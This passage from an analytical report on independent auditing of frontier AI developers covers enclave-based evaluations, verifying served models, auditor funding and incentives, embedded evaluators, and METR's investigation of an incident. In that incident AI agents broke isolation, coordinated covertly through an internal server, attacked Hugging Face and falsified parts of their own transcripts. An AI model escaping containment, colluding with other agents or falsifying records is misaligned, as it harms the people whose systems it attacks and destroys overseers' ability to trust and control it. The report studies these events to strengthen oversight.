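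An earlier trial pointed to the same problem. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used stand-ins for real secrets: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset. Creating, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files and computing the result took only 71 seconds of that. A real evaluation would probably take far longer, because lawyers would have valuable secrets to argue over. The trial also left the model's design visible to the evaluator. It did not show that two organisations would trust an enclave with their actual secrets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, but the Gemini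 pilot did.

### How far the evaluators still had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues disclose several ways in which the pilot fell short of the design. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. As a result, neither AVERI's inspection nor the automatic check could cover all the code. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

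AVERI also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google publishes the expected hashes and the source code, and outsiders have validated the build process, but these provide weaker assurance than reproducing the build. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report.

Together, these gaps matter because the evaluators were trying to hide their questions from Google itself. An enclave's protection usually depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together. Here the cloud company also owned the model, supplied code that nobody outside had fully inspected, and helped verify the certificate. The pilot made an accidental leak much less likely, but it did not rule out Google deliberately obtaining the questions. Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's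 test prompts" is therefore stronger than what the pilot proved.

Running the enclave on another company's cloud would remove part of the conflict, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre and rely on the enclave to protect them. The 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia provided the attestation services.

Size is a bigger obstacle to wider use. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been on general release for over a year, so testing it shows little about whether the method could handle a new flagship model. The weights of the largest models take up several terabytes, far more than one H100 can hold. Spreading such a model across many chips requires encrypting the connections between them, and the timing of their messages could reveal details of the model's design. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of chips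 next.

### Flaws inside the enclave

Commercial services that use enclaves have already been breached. Several companies sell "private inference", in which a customer's prompts go straight to a model inside an enclave. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches in November 2026. At Phala, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the enclave was not protecting the prompts. At NEAR AI, the enclave worked as intended, but the program inside it had flaws. The company had never set an administrator password for software that served its models, and an attacker used a second flaw to get in and run malicious code.

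An accurate attestation would not have prevented the breach at NEAR AI, because it identifies the software without showing whether the software is secure. Outside reviewers had examined the system for months. They reported the missing password in August but overlooked the two flaws that the attacker combined with it. Miller also describes a weakness in another service, Venice, that four volunteer reviews had missed, including Miller's own. These oversights give an auditor reason to keep the software inside the enclave small and to pay specialists to attack it, because reading the code once before approving it is not enough.

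### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

Even a flawless enclave does not show that customers get the model the evaluator tested. None of the pilot's seven steps compares the uploaded weights with those behind the public service, so a dishonest developer could upload a more cautious version for the test. The enclave also cannot show that the questions were good or that the answers reflected the model's full ability.

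Routine updates can make the deployed model differ from the one that was tested, even when the developer is honest. In April 2025 a change to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined whether OpenAI's labels could provide a link. OpenAI sends some replies with a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced them. The researchers sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names for two months and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's replies. The codes varied even for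 the four names that included a date, which is supposed to fix the version.

A code may change because a request reached different hardware or serving software, so the finding does not mean that OpenAI kept swapping the models. But because OpenAI does not publicly explain exactly what each code means, an auditor cannot use the codes to tell a harmless change of server from a change that matters.

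A stronger method would have the serving machines identify the model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running both the audit and the public service inside enclaves. During the audit, the enclave computes hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions, and signs a statement that ties these hashes to the result. This statement is added to a public log. When the developer later loads a model to serve customers, another enclave computes the model's hash and does not start if it differs from the one in the log. Each reply then carries a signature that links it to the audited model and its test result.

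The researchers built a prototype with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their enclave had no graphics chip, so it produced only about 2 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed version scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, though a difference in the amount of text each could process may explain part of the gap. The protocol can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the auditor would still need evidence that the two behave alike. The Gemini pilot suggests that newer chips can avoid much of this cost for models that fit on a single chip.

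For Tern 2, this would make the one-off comparison of hashes continuous. Northgate's public servers would sign every reply with hashes of the weights, system prompt and filter they were running, and the auditor could check the signatures from an ordinary customer account. If Northgate loosened the filter, the hashes would no longer match. This works only if the filter runs inside the enclave. Internal deployment would still need its own check.

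Developers have their own reason to adopt signed replies, which would help them detect tampering with a model by an employee or intruder. According to FAR.AI's report, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of weights.

### Cheaper checks on the served model

Some newer methods don't require running the whole service in enclaves. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* proposes that the developer make a compact record of the model's internal activity as it writes a reply, then publish a hash of the record. The verifier chooses which parts to inspect only after the hash is published, so the developer can't alter those parts without the record failing to match the hash. The verifier then checks whether the parts fit the expected model. In tests, creating the record added at most 2.1% overhead to running the model. The method covers only the sessions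 that someone audits.

Another approach is to rerun the model. With *DiFR* (2025), a verifier feeds each prompt and reply through the declared model, using the same settings and random seed, and calculates whether any differences are small enough to be rounding errors. Changing the weights or numerical precision should produce larger differences. The verifier needs the weights, so a closed model would have to be checked on the developer's premises or in an enclave.

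If a developer will not cooperate, the auditor has to rely on the model's outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a cheap test in which the tester repeatedly asks a model for a random number between 1 and 100. Models differ in which numbers they pick most often, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. The model served can differ from the one advertised, at least when a company hosts another developer's model. The same paper cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights.

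*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes giving a trusted auditor secret material for checking a model's identity from the reasoning summaries shown to users. The material needs to stay secret because a developer that knows the auditor's prompts can train a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore advise sending such tests from varied accounts and locations so they look like ordinary traffic. Even then, a matching fingerprint only makes it more likely that the model is unchanged, and the tests may miss a small change to a filter.

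## Who selects, pays and protects the auditor

None of these checks will help if the auditor would rather not find a problem. Suppose Northgate hires its own auditor for Tern 2. If the auditor writes a harsh report, it could lose the contract for Tern 3, and a reputation for harshness could drive away other clients. Northgate can hire a more lenient firm next time, so it doesn't need to offer a bribe. A firm that skips some of the tests can also charge less than one that runs them all.

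Credit ratings have a similar weakness. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also reports a field experiment in India that tested a remedy for this kind of conflict in pollution audits.

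### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the audit firm. On paper, the regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

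Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other plants stayed in the ordinary system.

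| | Ordinary audits (240 plants) | Reformed audits (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool that the researchers had raised |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | Unannounced repeats of a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

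Staff from independent engineering colleges did the re-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, without warning the auditors, they also re-measured a sample of plants audited under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously low ones. The reform reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year 15 firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports across the two. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved, rather than just attracting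 honest ones.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

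Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. Without re-checks, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency, and without an adequate fee they would still have a reason to skip measurements. The researchers also have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The reform did not make plants more willing to take part. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, with no significant difference between the groups.

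### What carries over to AI

The argument for paying auditors a fixed fee from a source the company does not control also applies to AI, because AI auditors face the same temptation to please a paying client. Random assignment is harder to copy. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, and more of them volunteered for the reformed system than the researchers could use. OpenAI's first embedded assessors, announced in November 2026, numbered four and had different specialities. A random draw from such a small group could easily pick one without the right expertise. For Tern 2, it would be more practical for a body outside Northgate to choose among the qualified groups and to let Northgate object only with written reasons.

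Re-checks work best on questions where two teams should get the same answer. A second team could rerun Tern 2's simulated intrusions with the same tools and token budget, or recompute the hash of its weights. But two competent auditors might disagree about whether the release committee took an objection seriously, and no measurement would settle the disagreement. Paying auditors for accuracy on such questions, as measured by a re-check, would encourage them to guess what the second team will think.

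AI audits may also need a higher rate of re-checks. If a second team repeats a random 20% of an auditor's checks, its chance of catching an auditor who falsified *k* of them is about 1 − 0.8ᵏ. The chance is 89% for ten false results but only 20% for one. An auditor in Gujarat took many readings, but the decision on Tern 2 depends on six claims, and one false claim could be enough to put a dangerous model on sale. So the second team should repeat every check that could have stopped the release.

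The largest difference is enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, which gave plants a reason to care about honest reports. An AI auditor who works at the developer's invitation has no comparable power, and the developer can withdraw the invitation.

### Who pays and who chooses

A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", as well as pooled industry funding. He was most confident that auditors need an explicit policy on money. Without one, he expects them to drift towards taking it from the companies they audit and lowering their standards, as he thinks happened in financial auditing.

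AVERI, his own organisation, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab do give it API credits, which pay for using a model through the developer's programming interface. METR has long taken a similar position. It has accepted no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has used free model access and compute credits. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

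Free credits create a smaller conflict of interest than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. But a group that depends on them for large experiments would have to scale back if the company withdrew them. Auditors who accept credits should disclose the amount and have enough money to buy the same access.

| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
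| The company pays and chooses | Anthropic's appointment of Accenture | Quick to arrange, with ample money | The auditor may go easy to keep the client |
| The company pays but does not choose | Brundage's suggestion | The company cannot shop for a lenient auditor | Somebody trustworthy has to make the choice |
| Companies pay into a common pool | The Gujarat pool is the nearest model, though plants did not pay into it | No single company can cut off an auditor's income | Companies that control the pool could still favour lenient auditors |
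| Government pays | The UK's AI Security Institute | The auditor does not need the company's money | Budgets and political priorities change |
| Nobody pays the auditor for the work | AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | The auditor has no fee to lose | Donors have to support it, and the company still controls access |

A pool of audit money, with an outside body choosing the auditor, would come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, but someone would have to run it. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry standards body. If the developers also had that body run the pool and appoint auditors, they would collectively be choosing their own auditors.

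Unpaid work may be the safest option for now, but it is hard to expand. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their arrangement over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. METR raised far less in its six months of fundraising, and that money also has to cover research and incident investigations.

### The promises of September 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Sam Altman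 promised similar access at OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, will do the work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture's staff would attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic would pay for this directly, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither yet existed. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

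An open letter published the same day set a standard that this appointment does not appear to meet. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) drew more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for at least five things:

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
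- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should limit redactions to a few protected interests.
- Companies should not retaliate, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that will survive an unflattering report.
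- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' data.

Accenture's use of Claude Code looks like the kind of other business the signatories wanted to rule out. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but its evaluators would report on a company whose product many of their colleagues use and whose goodwill matters to Accenture's managers.

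Several signatories lead organisations that could do this work themselves, so they also had an interest in the outcome. David Duvenaud, who signed the letter and once led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, told Vennavally-Rao (2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*) that evaluators must have no conflicts of interest and must be protected from retaliation. He also warned against political capture, a risk that public funding would not remove.

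### What the developers then offered

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. METR sent six people, who received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and talking to several others, including Hugging Face.

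METR soon used the access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders could not have learned from a public model. METR published its main conclusions about risk from this study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

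Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", but OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

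*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace. Transluce can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

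Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. The company studies models' internal computations, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of independence, but an assessor may find it hard to be impartial about a company that could buy it. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's promise.

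Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to staff who were not on the approved list.

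### Minders, vetoes and work for rivals

Developers worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators discussed having company staff watch the evaluation teams and barring reviewers from working at two laboratories at once. They also disputed control over what evaluators could publish.

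The worry is reasonable, and attackers can target even an honest evaluator. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. But the proposed restrictions could make audits much less useful.

A minder can stop an evaluator from copying files, but employees are unlikely to criticise a launch decision in front of a colleague who might tell their manager. Minders should therefore stay out of interviews. When an evaluator inspects especially valuable code, the company could log access to the machine instead of putting someone in the room.

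A bar on working for rivals could apply to individuals, which would let METR send separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI and keep their notes apart. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to give up one of the two companies. Each developer might then have its own evaluator, which would have fewer alternative clients and could not compare practices between companies. A limited bar on individuals, perhaps with a waiting period before they move to a competitor, seems a better compromise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

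Developers may also want to approve individual evaluators. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds, but a company could use them as a pretext to keep out its most persistent critics. The auditor should record the reason for each rejection and publish the number of rejections.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for deep access. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before outsiders usually test a model, so a test of the finished version would have come too late. Someone inside the company can look for such problems earlier, in training records, monitoring logs and conversations with staff.

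But insiders can become too sympathetic to the company. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment shows that better incentives can still change what auditors report. However, the Gujarat auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator may spend months among the people whose work is under review.

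In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before it began working inside the company. METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client company would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

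The point about authority is hard to dispute. The argument that METR's ties make it lenient is weaker, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence before, including the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. Few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked or socialised together, so excluding everyone with a connection would leave very little expertise. A more workable rule would exclude people with close relationships at the company or a financial interest in it, and require the others to disclose their connections.

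Many outsiders with ordinary access would be much harder to capture. They come from a wider range of fields, can repeat one another's tests, and may try attacks that six insiders never think of. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or find out who objected to a release.

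Auditing a deployment decision therefore requires a small team with deep access. The signatories of the open letter wanted embedded evaluation to complement wider access for independent researchers. The embedded team and the independent researchers can also check each other's findings. If the embedded team reports that Tern 2's filter blocks nearly all attacks but outside researchers keep getting through it, somebody should investigate the difference.

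### Researchers whom nobody invited

Outside researchers can provide that check only if the company lets them work. To test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it to. The company's monitoring may flag the request as misuse, and the company may close the account. Some useful methods, such as spreading test questions across several accounts, look even more suspicious. A researcher who publishes an embarrassing result may also fear a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service.

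A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows published rules. To be useful, it has to cover loss of account access as well as lawsuits, because either can end a project. Northgate could promise not to sue or permanently ban researchers who avoid other people's data, stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. If its automated systems closed a researcher's account by mistake, someone outside the team responsible for Tern 2 should hear the appeal.

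Attackers could claim to be researchers. Northgate could reduce this problem by letting people register in advance through a university or another trusted body, but it should not require its own approval, because it could then reject its critics. It could also judge people by what they did, distinguishing someone who demonstrates that a bypass works and reports it from someone who uses it to break into a hospital.

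A company that offers a safe harbour can waive only its own claims, so its promise would not bind a prosecutor or the owner of another system that a researcher disrupted. A safe harbour also gives outsiders no new access, so it cannot replace an audit.

### Staff who talk to auditors

Employees have more to lose than outside researchers, and often know more. In January 2026 OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* gave staff a written procedure for raising safety concerns, with sections on retaliation and on reporting outside the company. AIWI, a group that campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

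The rules for OpenAI's embedded assessors show how hard it is to turn a general right to talk into a private conversation. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI can therefore learn who contacted Apollo before the employee has explained the problem. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee with no documents may reasonably conclude that speaking up is not worth the risk.

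### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A dispute in October 2026 made that risk much easier to imagine. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, reporting that the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

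The three denied this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports their account. Korbak had heard that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

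OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called their conduct a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not specify in the statement what information the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

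Outsiders cannot tell from this who was right. The accounts may be partly compatible, since someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still send the auditor something they shouldn't. A company must be able to discipline staff who leak its secrets, and publishing the details of the alleged breach might reveal more secrets. But if OpenAI punished the researchers for being candid with METR, it would probably give a similar explanation.

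The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to auditors in either case. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". An employee who does not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid the same mistake, so the safest response is to tell auditors as little as possible.

A developer and its auditor can reduce this uncertainty before the work starts. Northgate could give its staff written permission to answer any question within the audit's scope, list the few subjects that need clearance, and provide a secure channel for documents, which would not count as leaks if sent that way. If Northgate later wanted to dismiss someone who had spoken to the auditor, it would first have to show the evidence to a board committee that did not report to the chief executive. The auditor could then interview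 the employee privately and state in the report whether the dismissal had limited the audit.

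## Checking that the evidence is complete and genuine

Staff who feel free to talk can tell an auditor what the records leave out, but the auditor still has to check the records. Suppose Northgate hands over the logs of its simulated intrusions. The logs could be accurate but leave out a run in which Tern 2 completed 31 tasks, or they could cover every run but contain altered results.

To test whether the logs are genuine, the auditor picks an entry and looks for independent evidence that the event happened. Financial auditors call this vouching. To test whether the logs are complete, the auditor starts from a separate record and looks for the matching log, which is called tracing. For example, Northgate's computing cluster keeps its own list of jobs. If the list shows that staff ran the full set of intrusions six times and the auditor has logs from only four, the logs from two runs are missing,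 which the auditor could not have discovered by reading the other four.

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a useful example of this work because METR described its methods and their shortcomings at length. METR was investigating an incident, but an auditor of a deployment decision would have to check similar records.

### The attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, using 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other.

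METR reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal server, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

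### The terms of the investigation

METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July. Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, began work at OpenAI that evening with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

The three had to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the question of whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

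OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July, but the agreed period began on 26 June, though nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The dates excluded May, when the agents began using unauthorised message boards, and 19 July, when they gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said it started the period on the day a model first gained administrator access to the internal server, but the terms did not let METR check whether that was the first time.

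The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff assembled it. OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol for free to analyse the data, and they used about $400,000 worth. At first, the model's safeguards against cyberattacks interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI gave the investigators access without those safeguards.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

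Each transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI initially provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That method suits a security team working out how a break-in happened, but it gives an auditor a poor sample. It favours the agents most obviously involved, so the auditor can't tell how many others saw the message board and did something else.

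The message board gave METR a separate record to compare with the transcripts. During the second visit, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the agents behind only three of those. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 15 is 4% to 48%, so probably more than half was missing, but METR could not say how much. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

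METR had already told OpenAI what data it would need to be confident that it had seen everything relevant, and had offered to proceed without the data if its report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time. METR's next draft warned that METR could be missing important events. OpenAI then collected a more complete set of data and invited the investigators back. METR does not say whether the warning changed OpenAI's mind, but the right to describe gaps gives an auditor some leverage over a company that would rather not have them published.

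For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for the message board's name. Some were also in the earlier set, and together the two sets came to about 1,300. METR also had the board itself, with over 70,000 messages and files.

The additional transcripts changed the findings. With 285 transcripts, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been, but with 1,300 it could follow messages from writer to reader and reconstruct large joint projects. It also discovered that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in one of the projects, was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, METR would have missed the falsified records.

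### Tracing 100 messages

METR repeated its coverage check on the larger set with a new random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. The sample did not include files that agents had shared. An AI model searched the transcripts for where an agent wrote each message. It found both the agent and the action for 93 messages, found only the agent for six, and could not trace the remaining message.

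| What METR found in its transcripts | Messages out of 100 | Exact 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 | 86.1% to 97.1% |
| The agent, with or without the action | 99 | 94.6% to 99.97% |

The lower limit is 94.6% because, if the agents in METR's transcripts had written exactly that share of all the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain 99 or more of their messages only 2.5% of the time. If the true share were smaller, such a result would be even less likely. The upper limit is the share at which a sample would contain 99 or fewer of their messages only 2.5% of the time.

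METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a reasonable best guess, but slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. Many of the transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that they captured a bit over 90% of the activity, though the true figure could be as low as 86%. A separate calculation suggested that 3–4% of the agents' activity was lost when their virtual machines reset. This is consistent with the sample, but OpenAI redacted part of the method. METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101 messages instead of 100, which makes little difference to the result.

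A larger sample would not solve the check's other problems. An agent that read the board and then acted alone would leave no message to trace. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, though OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the internal server. METR did not examine that estimate carefully. The AI model doing the search could also miss things. In the earlier set of transcripts, it traced 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face to the agents that wrote them, while OpenAI's more detailed search later traced six.

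Northgate's auditor could use the same method by drawing 100 jobs at random from the cluster's list and looking for their logs. If all 100 logs were there, the missing share would be at most about 3% by the 3/*n* bound. But Northgate might have left out only one run, the one in which Tern 2 completed 31 intrusions, and a random sample would probably miss it. The auditor should therefore account for every run of any test that could have stopped the release, and sample the rest.

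### Whether the records were genuine

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, but an attestation is only the word of the company under investigation. Other organisations' records are better evidence. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. An auditor of a deployment decision will rarely have a victim's records, but could use a cloud provider's bills, or emails that outside testers received at the time.

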